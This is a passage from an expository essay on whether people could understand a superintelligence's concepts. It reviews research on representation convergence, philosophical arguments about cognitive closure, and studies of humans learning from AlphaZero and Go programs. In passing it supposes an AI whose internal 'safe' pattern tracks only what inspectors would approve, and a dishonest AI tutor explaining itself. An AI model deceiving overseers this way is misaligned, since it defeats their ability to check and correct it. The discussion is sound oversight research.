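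Gröger and colleagues found two sources of false agreement. The first is width, the length of a network's activations. When activations are long compared with the number of items, global measures show similarity even between unrelated networks. The local measure is much less vulnerable, because unrelated networks would share only about 1% of neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023). The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a good match, and two 40-layer networks offer 1,600. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if their concepts became no more alike.

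To correct for this, they shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, τ, becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below τ counts as zero. If the raw score is 0.7 and τ is 0.6, the calibrated score is 0.25.

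They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how strongly each measure of similarity was correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

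After calibration, the global scores no longer rose systematically with model size, but the local scores did. Larger models agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models, although the smaller video models didn't show the trend.

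This removes much of the evidence for the Platonic version but doesn't refute it, since networks whose representations matched globally would also match on neighbours. The language models also date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than today's best systems.

Researchers still disagree about what the models share. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) looks for it in the directions from one item to another rather than in the items' positions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the similarity between two models depends on the inputs researchers choose as well as on the models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share some structure but rejects the Platonic version of this claim, partly because it is unclear what the models are supposed to converge to.

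### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

All these tests compare models with each other, and models may agree for reasons that have little to do with the world or with human concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On CKA, one of the global similarity measures, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so its high score must come from something else, such as the shared architecture or the width effect that Gröger and colleagues describe.

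Models also share their data, since most learn from text and photographs that people made. This is a decent reason to expect human-like concepts in current models, but a weaker reason to expect them in a superintelligence that learned mainly from its own experiments.

Different image classifiers can rely on the same patterns in photographs, including some that people don't notice or can't make sense of. Researchers have trained classifiers on these patterns alone, and the classifiers still recognised ordinary photographs. The same patterns worked for networks with different architectures. They might reflect something real about the objects, or only a quirk of the photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns that the Platonic hypothesis may treat spurious correlations as genuine representation.

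Comparisons with brains are more relevant. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes earlier research that found systematic correspondences between stages of processing in the cortex and layers of artificial networks. These correspondences are evidence of some common structure, but they do not show whether a network has a particular concept, such as a load-bearing wall.

A model can also contain a human concept without using it for its own reasoning. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example of a tree. To predict what people will write, a language model has to learn what they will call a tree, including fakes that fool them. It has less need for the concept people would reach after unlimited study of biology. A superhuman system might therefore use human concepts to predict people and its own concepts to predict everything else. If an engineer found a clear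 pattern for "safe" inside the network, that pattern might represent only the system's prediction of what inspectors would approve.

### Yudkowsky and Wentworth

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not think in the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought its thoughts would probably not translate well into human terms even if people could read the numbers that encode them. Wentworth quotes this passage in his 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and suggests that most of their disagreement about AI comes from this point. He gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

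Wentworth also considers what would follow if a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's concepts were too long to fit in the system. People could not reliably instruct the system, because it could not represent what their words mean. Interpretability would yield rough correlations that failed in new situations, and better methods wouldn't fix this. Wentworth says a 99% chance of doom would then be a reasonable estimate. If most human concepts have fairly short translations, these ways of controlling an AI become possible.

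Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to think that concepts converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely identified the concept before they hear the word. Researchers using tools such as sparse autoencoders find many patterns in neural networks that people can interpret. People can also merge parts of separately trained networks with some success. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues, but the later recalibration weakens that evidence.

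Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth's essay is milder than his list. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and says he wouldn't be surprised to find "distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, people call something easy to understand if it takes them little effort. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, heavily reflective.

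Lucius Bushnaq, another participant in the discussion, answers that an AI would need such concepts to predict people. Someone predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem does better if they know the right answer. An AI predicting how people will try and fail to describe their values would likewise do better if it clearly understood what they were trying to describe. This is a good reason to expect the AI to have a concept of human values, but, as with the tree, it might use the concept only to predict people.

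Yudkowsky suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether training can reliably give an AI the goal its developers intend, even if that goal translates well into the AI's concepts. Wentworth doubts they differ much on this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either.

Nobody can test these predictions directly yet, because there are no data on generally superhuman systems, as AISafety.info notes. If Yudkowsky's milder view is right, the firm's engineers would find the stress calculations fairly familiar but would have more trouble with the pages where the system weighs its own options or judges what it finds difficult. An overseer worried about the system's intentions would most want to understand those pages.

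## Whether some concepts are beyond human understanding

Suppose the quantity on page 40,212 matches no concept that people have, and the superintelligence is willing to teach it to the engineers. They might learn it in an afternoon, learn it after ten years of study, or never understand it. Philosophers have argued mostly about the last possibility, and they began long before language models existed.

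### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys presumably can't grasp what an electron is, and armadillos can't do elementary arithmetic. The human brain also evolved, so McGinn sees no reason to expect it to be able to grasp everything. A property we couldn't grasp would still be real. We might even see that something needed explaining, as children often do, without being able to form the explanation.

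The linguist Noam Chomsky had similarly distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Many questions remain unanswered only because nobody has had the time or money to answer them. To show that a question is a mystery, one has to find something in the way people think that prevents them from answering it.

McGinn tries to do this for consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains why brains have experiences, and argues that we can't form the concept of P:

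1. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
2. Perception shows us things in space, and no spatial property of the brain seems able to explain experience.
3. Inference from what we perceive doesn't help, because explaining physical data only ever calls for more physical concepts.
4. We have no other way of forming concepts about the natural world.

The third premise is easy to doubt. Physicists have explained their data with concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are very unlike anything people perceive, and it is unclear how far this can go. McGinn himself mentions John Locke, who thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us because our ideas of matter come from the senses. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

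Even if McGinn is right, his argument doesn't imply that a superintelligence would do better. He says the limit comes from how we form concepts, so a large increase in general intelligence would not remove it. A system that formed concepts as we do, only faster and with more memory, would have the same limit. One that formed them differently might not, and McGinn thinks such a mind would have to be very different from ours.

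### Using a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates being able to produce a true theory of a property with finding a theory intuitive. People can do one without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy is easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics is well confirmed, and physicists use its equations accurately, but they cannot picture how a particle can be in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn's evidence is mostly people's bafflement, which suggests at most that we would never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive. To support his conclusion, he would need to show that no future science could state that theory.

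McGinn could reply that his definition concerns grasping a property, so a formula that nobody grasps is not a counterexample. But the formula might be enough for the engineers. Physicists who work with quantum mechanics have all four grades of understanding described earlier. They can check a derivation, restate it, predict new cases, and say what to change in an experiment to get a different result. They lack only the feeling that the theory makes sense. If the engineers understood the quantity on page 40,212 that well, they would know enough to decide about the power station.

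Intuitions also change. At first, the ideas that the earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill contradicted common sense as much as quantum mechanics does now.

### Ants, cats and people

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) argues against Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine that understands something should be able to transfer its knowledge to a person. Schwartz asks why we should expect this when nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat. A cat's brain has about 10 trillion synapses and a human's about 100 trillion, and he expected language models to pass 100 trillion parameters before the end of this decade and keep growing. He notes that physicists value symmetries partly because they make a theory simpler to understand, and suggests that machines may appreciate even more powerful concepts that people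 never will.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer develops such an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, through imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food and predators, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus.

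In a third memoir, the humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The power-station firm would face a similar drawback if it built only what its engineers could follow.

Conitzer accepts that the analogy is strained. For one thing, ants and people both evolved, while people would design the AI. A more serious problem is that the analogy assumes its conclusion, that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants. A cat doesn't understand addition either, so its failure to understand calculus is little evidence about the limits of a mind that has mastered both.

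Conitzer also considers whether people could, with a lot of effort and help, follow a superintelligence well enough to weigh in on its decisions. This would require that nothing important is fundamentally beyond what people can learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. As evidence against it, he cites quantum physics, which people still don't understand intuitively after a century. Vlerick and Boudry use the same example to show how much people can do without intuitive understanding.

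### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch is confident. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that can be explained at all, a claim known as explanatory universality. His case against superhuman concepts goes roughly as follows:

1. A human brain with enough external memory can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
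2. If another mind's advantage over ours is only speed and memory, we can make it up with tools, from pencils to computers.
3. If the advantage is of some other kind, which no tool could make up, then part of the world is inexplicable to us in principle. Deutsch considers this no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

In Deutsch's view, a mind either can keep creating new explanations without limit or it can't, and people can. He rejects the idea of a ladder with ants, cats, people and superintelligences on successive rungs. If he is right, no mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

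McGinn's position shows what is wrong with the third premise. He holds that consciousness has an entirely natural explanation that our kind of mind can't form. He may be mistaken, but he isn't appealing to the supernatural. He also gives a counterexample to the idea that a rational creature can acquire every concept. People can't form the concept of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, even if that experience is simple. Deutsch could answer that we don't have the bat's experience but might still be able to explain it. His claim would then still cover power stations, although it might not cover everything about minds unlike ours.

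### Running a program by hand

Deutsch's first premise rests on solid mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed what a person can calculate with pencil and paper by following fixed rules, and described a simple machine that can do the same. Such a machine can run any program a modern computer can, so a patient person with enough paper could also run any program, including a superintelligence.

Doing even a small model's computation by hand would take many lifetimes. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that added six months to August, has about eight billion parameters, the numbers fixed by its training. To produce one token, it needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 16 billion operations. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation and worked 2,000 hours a year for 50 years would complete 36 million of them, so one token would take about 440 working lives.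 Copying out the parameters at 500 to a page would fill 16 million pages.

A large team could split up the model's arithmetic, but its members still wouldn't learn how the model adds months. They would have calculated every number in its circles without knowing which numbers mattered or that they formed circles. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that following rules doesn't by itself produce understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People can also understand a computation without carrying it out, as Goodfire's researchers did when they found the circles without doing the model's sums by hand.

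A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. This wouldn't help an engineer who wanted to understand a superintelligence's reasoning. If she carried out its computations by hand, the system that understood the reasoning would be the superintelligence itself, and she would only be a component of it.

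Deutsch thinks people come to understand things by guessing explanations and criticising them, and he doesn't claim that carrying out a computation amounts to understanding. If so, the universality of computation shows only that a person with tools can do any kind of calculation. It leaves open whether human guesses can reach every good explanation and whether every explanation fits into a human mind.

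Memory matters because thinking with a concept means holding it in mind along with several others. Definitions and notation let people treat many ideas as a single unit, as they do with the term "fundamental group". A difficult concept may therefore be learnable if a series of intermediate concepts leads up to it, each small enough to hold in mind.

A human lifetime then limits how long the series can be. If each concept takes six months to learn, as in the learning version of the argument from time, a person could learn 100 in a 50-year career. If the quantity on page 40,212 came at the end of a series of 300 concepts and nobody found a way to skip any, nobody would have time to learn it, even though no single step was too hard.

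### Whether an untranslatable mind makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't even make sense of a mind whose concepts are wholly unlike ours. In simplified form, the argument of his essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is:

1. A wholly different set of concepts would belong to a language that we couldn't translate at all.
2. For it to count as a way of describing the world, many of its sentences would have to be true.
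3. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement is a translation.
4. So we have no clear idea of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to call it a language.

Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument by imagining people whose mental age never passes nine. They couldn't understand Maxwell's equations. If one of them reasoned like Davidson, he would wrongly conclude that nobody could have thoughts his people couldn't translate.

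Davidson's argument gives the engineers some encouragement. They can use the parts of the superintelligence's report that they understand, such as its mentions of steel, loads and earthquakes, to work on the rest. But they worry that they may be unable to learn a few of its concepts, and an argument against total failure of translation doesn't rule that out. Davidson thought that when translation fails only in part, we can never be certain whether the other party has different concepts or just different beliefs.

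Davidson also considered a chain of translations. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He objected that we wouldn't know that the Saturnians were translating. Developers could set up such a chain by having each generation of models explain the next generation to the previous one. This would partly answer Davidson's objection, because developers could test whether an explanation helped its recipient predict what the newer model would do.

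A translation that seems to work may still be wrong. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine to neural networks. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit, but the word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, an image classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. Anyone who took its "wolf" label to mean wolf would have been right about most of those photographs. Engineers could make the same mistake with a quantity they think they recognise.

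### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues start from the network instead of from language. They use M for the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The rest are the model's xeno-representations:

X = M \ H

These definitions don't guarantee that X has any members. The formal argument concerns the much larger set of all properties, where a property is any way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups. If we treat the states as infinite in number, Cantor's theorem shows that the properties can't all be put in a numbered list, even an infinitely long one. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, which can all be put in such a list, so some properties have no finite description.

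Real networks store numbers to a limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties. Anyone could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it, but the lists would be impractically long. A network of two on/off units has four states and 16 properties. A network of ten has 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits.

For Llama, one activation takes up 65,536 bits, so N, the number of possible activations, has almost 20,000 digits. A million pages of text hold about 24 billion bits, so there are at most 2^(24 billion) different million-page reports. That number is negligible compared with 2^N, the number of properties. The gap between properties and descriptions is no longer infinite, but almost all properties are still too complex to describe in a million pages.

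This proves that most possible properties can't be described in practice. As Pierucci and colleagues say, it doesn't prove that a trained model uses any of them. Most are arbitrary divisions that correspond to nothing in the model's computation. By their definition, a representation must reliably track some regularity and contribute to what the model does.

Llama can't use more than a tiny share of the 2^N properties either. It computes every distinction it makes from its eight billion parameters, so the 16 million pages that list them, together with the rules for using them, describe all those distinctions. The remaining difference between Llama and a person is that 16 million pages are far more than a person can take in. Some of the distinctions may also have far shorter descriptions, as the circles do.

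### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Whether X is empty is therefore an empirical question, and Pierucci and colleagues think existing experiments are biased. Most methods start with a human label, such as refusal or sentiment, and look for a matching pattern in the network. Researchers who search this way will mostly find familiar concepts, even if the network contains others.

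Their alternative is to locate a pattern and measure its effects first, and only then try to interpret it by describing the distinction it marks in concepts people have. Biologists have partly done this with sperm-whale calls. They have found stable units and structure in the calls, but much of what the calls do is still unknown.

A candidate xeno-representation would have to pass three tests:

- The same pattern appears reliably across a defined range of contexts.
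- Changing it has specific effects on the model's computation or behaviour. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.
- Attempts to label it in human terms give weak or unstable results, while the pattern itself stays stable.

Researchers should find candidates in one set of data and test them in another, with the procedure fixed beforehand. Otherwise, they could search many patterns and outcomes until a pair matched by chance. Pierucci and colleagues also propose a statistical comparison between two hypotheses: that the intervention merely disrupts the model, and that it also has an effect of its own. A result of 20 in favour of the second hypothesis would mean that the data are 20 times as probable under it as under the first.

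They give an invented example of a pattern in a model that responds to a false promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes what a law means, and a late branch that changes a program's result. The label "broken expectation" roughly fits all four. If that label kept failing to predict which new cases would activate the pattern, but the pattern's effects on the model stayed the same, the pattern would be a good candidate for a concept beyond human understanding.

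The third test can't show that a concept is beyond people, because there may be a label that nobody has found yet. If someone in 1800 had run these tests on a modern language model, the pattern for entropy might have passed all three. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that the test can show such a limit. They hope researchers will move from locating such patterns to partly translating them and, where possible, understanding them.

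They report no actual xeno-representation, but they suggest looking for one among systems trained to cooperate with each other. Kottur and colleagues, whose work they review, found that such agents could develop protocols that were nearly perfect for the task but that people could hardly interpret. This kind of training rewards messages for being useful to another machine, whether or not a human can understand them.

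### Whether accuracy must cost interpretability

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Xiu Li (2026) makes the much stronger claim that as a system's predictions approach the best that its environment allows, its interpretability for a fixed observer must fall.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature. A mind with power P can therefore handle only so much complexity in one step of duration Δt:

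B ≈ P × Δt / (kT ln 2)

Li defines understanding a strategy as breaking it into a chain of steps that each stay within the observer's limit B. If a strategy is "algorithmically irreducible", no such chain exists for a human. People could then check that the strategy succeeded but never know why it did.

The limit is far too high to explain why people fail to understand things. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at body temperature B is roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Llama's parameters total about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, so thermodynamics would allow a person to take in the entire network about 50 billion times a second. Li could substitute a much lower limit from psychology, but the claim would then no longer follow from physics.

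Li also assumes, without showing, that a superintelligence's strategies would be irreducible. Any calculation by a digital computer breaks down into trivial steps that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, so there is always a chain of steps a person could follow in the literal sense. But there may be no short chain whose steps mean something to people. Li's main example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first dismissed the move as a mistake but later saw that it was decisive, so it is poor evidence that people could never understand it.

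Accuracy and simplicity can also improve together. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions better than earlier systems of circles, and they are easier to state. Li's claim is more plausible when only fine detail is left to predict. Schwartz gives an example from particle physics, where neural networks identify top quarks from their decay products much better than traditional methods do. Physicists may be able to extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz expects this gap to grow.

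The gap might come from a concept that physicists lack, or from thousands of small correlations, each of which a physicist could understand on its own. According to an earlier interpretability paper that Demichelis quotes, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why a model made a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contributed to it, even if the user can inspect each feature's weight.

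Li's own theory favours the second explanation. Under this theory, abstract principles take little capacity to represent, so minds of every size can share them, but only minds with enough capacity can hold detailed knowledge. If that is right, people should find a superintelligence's most general ideas the easiest to follow, and most of what they missed would be detail.

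## What people have learned from superhuman chess programs and machine-written proofs

Chess and Go are good places to find out whether people miss a superhuman program's concepts or only the detail. Programs have beaten the best players at both games for years, and people can test a strange idea by playing it. In mathematics, AI systems have begun to settle questions that people had tried and failed to answer.

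AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts, though the network started with none of these concepts. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for chess, but doesn't show what else the network contains.

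### Looking for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and humans don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. In the layer that chooses moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's games therefore seem to contain a few percent more variety of the kind the network represents, though some of the extra variety may not correspond to any useful idea.

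The researchers used AlphaZero's search, which explores possible continuations from a position, to find particular concepts. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had explored and rejected. They looked for a concept vector, a list of weights that gives the activations along the chosen line a higher score than those along the rejected ones. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would score them 5 and 1. A real activation in the late layer has 16,384 numbers, and the chosen line has to score higher at every step. The method also favours vectors with few non-zero weights, because a concept should leave out whatever is irrelevant.

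A plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. In that case the preferred line should have the lower score, so the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they chose positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. With a gap that size, the stronger version should score about 61% of the points in a match.

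### What the filters removed

This search produced many vectors that represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only the vectors that passed a test for teachability and then a test for novelty.

For the teachability test, the researchers collected prototypes, other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's plan from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

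To test whether a concept was novel, the researchers rebuilt its vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave a more accurate reconstruction at every point in the comparison.

The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every thousand vectors would pass both.

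Filtering biases the study towards success, because grandmasters never saw any concept that was too hard for the student network to learn from examples. The filter rejected 97.6% of the vectors, though many of those presumably didn't represent concepts. The student also had the same architecture as its teacher, so concepts that were easy for it to learn might be hard for a person, and vice versa. And the researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another, which excludes unteachable concepts. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't rule out that others are cognitively closed to them.

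The novelty filter may also let through ideas that grandmasters already know but have never had a chance to use, because it compares AlphaZero's games with games that people have played.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or explained anything in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

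| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. Each concept was also shown to only one grandmaster, so we don't know whether another would have learned it.

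No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so the second set may have been easier, or the teaching may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They think players this strong are less open to such prompting because they look for unobvious ideas all the time. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among the best-validated practical uses of interpretability, which is generous for an experiment with four participants.

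One puzzle shows the kind of idea a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only several moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

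Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The new part is combining the two and judging that the combination works in this position. The grandmasters called such ideas "clever" and "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

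It is much harder to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and Schut and colleagues admit that this isn't immediately clear even to them. They drew a graph linking the new concepts to ones with human names, and found that this concept was connected to gaining space and to recapturing material. Those links narrow down its meaning but don't define it. So a grandmaster could explain an individual plan and get somewhat better at predicting AlphaZero's choice in new positions, but nobody could state the general idea. That is some progress on the third of the four grades of understanding without fully reaching the second.

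### Go players since AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger test, because a whole profession has studied with superhuman programs. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The program that beat him apparently hadn't either, since a few months later it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had started with only the rules.

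Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

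Players also became more inventive. For each game, the researchers identified the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. Before superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored about 0.09 points lower.

The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that this isn't the whole explanation:

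- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players answered better even when their opponent had just departed from the program's recommended play.

These tests can show that players aren't just reciting openings. They are less good at ruling out partial copying, since a player may have learned a program's second choice, or a local pattern that turns up on many boards. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of an algorithm, and suggests that people copy machine solutions and then pass them on. Players who copy a move may also understand it.

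Other evidence makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The same article summarises a study by Choi and colleagues of nearly 750,000 moves (the count comes from the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*). Move quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

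People remain far behind superhuman Go programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the Elo scale holds over so large a gap, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

That gap comes partly from computing speed, so it doesn't measure how many concepts people have failed to learn. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A professional who understood every idea in AlphaGo Zero would still lose to it because it calculates so much faster. Still, Go shows that people can learn from a program far stronger than they are.

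### Teaching by conversation

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero only by example. They couldn't check why it had rejected the moves they preferred, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting future students play such moves and see the program's reply. Go professionals can already do much of this. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) explains that players became able to review an AI's strategies in various positions, instead of only studying its published games. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, almost a year after Lee Sedol's defeat. Perhaps being able to try moves against a program matters more than having a record of its games, although players may also have needed the year to absorb what they had seen.

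The proposal for agentic interpretability, described earlier, goes further by making a language model the tutor. Kim and colleagues also want the tutor to take the initiative and the student to learn how the tutor thinks. All their examples are hypothetical.

The grandmasters' third phase suggests how to test such a tutor. After the lessons, students would predict the system's choices in cases they hadn't seen, and researchers would compare their predictions with those of students who had the same examples but no conversation. Kim and colleagues explain that even this would be difficult, because each lesson depends on the student's questions and can't be repeated exactly. A second language model could play the student in early trials, but the final measure has to be whether people do some real task better, such as finding the fault in a model more quickly.

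A dishonest tutor is a greater problem. Kim and colleagues think researchers might be able to expose one by altering the network while it explains itself, much as neurosurgeons talk to a patient who is awake during an operation. The tutor would then have to keep its explanations consistent with whatever the alteration revealed.

### New words for machine concepts

Existing vocabulary may also make a machine's concepts harder to understand. Schut and colleagues point out that words are tied to ideas people already have, so any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts. If the quantity on page 40,212 is a little like stress and a little like temperature, an engineer who hears it called "stress" will draw wrong conclusions.

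Kim and colleagues therefore want people and machines to share new words. They cite work by Hewitt and colleagues that adds a word to a model's vocabulary, usually with a slightly different meaning from the nearest human word. For example, "machine good" would stand for the model's own notion of a good answer. A person could ask for an answer that is more "machine good", see how the answer changes, and ask why one answer is more "machine good" than another.

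This lets people ask about a concept before they understand it, much as chemists could experiment with acids before they knew what an acid was. But they learn nothing from the word alone, as the Hugging Face investigators found with "PHASEONE". A new word is also less useful the more its meaning changes between contexts. If the model used "machine good" differently in medicine and in poetry, someone who had learned it from poems could be badly misled about a diagnosis.

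### How a computer certifies a proof

In mathematics, people can rely on reasoning that no person has followed by checking it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. Lean is one of the most widely used. An author gives Lean some definitions, a statement that uses them, and a proof. Lean turns the proof into a chain of elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The test is the same for proofs of any length, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

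This solves the problems of length and of unfamiliar concepts that appear only inside the proof, but someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

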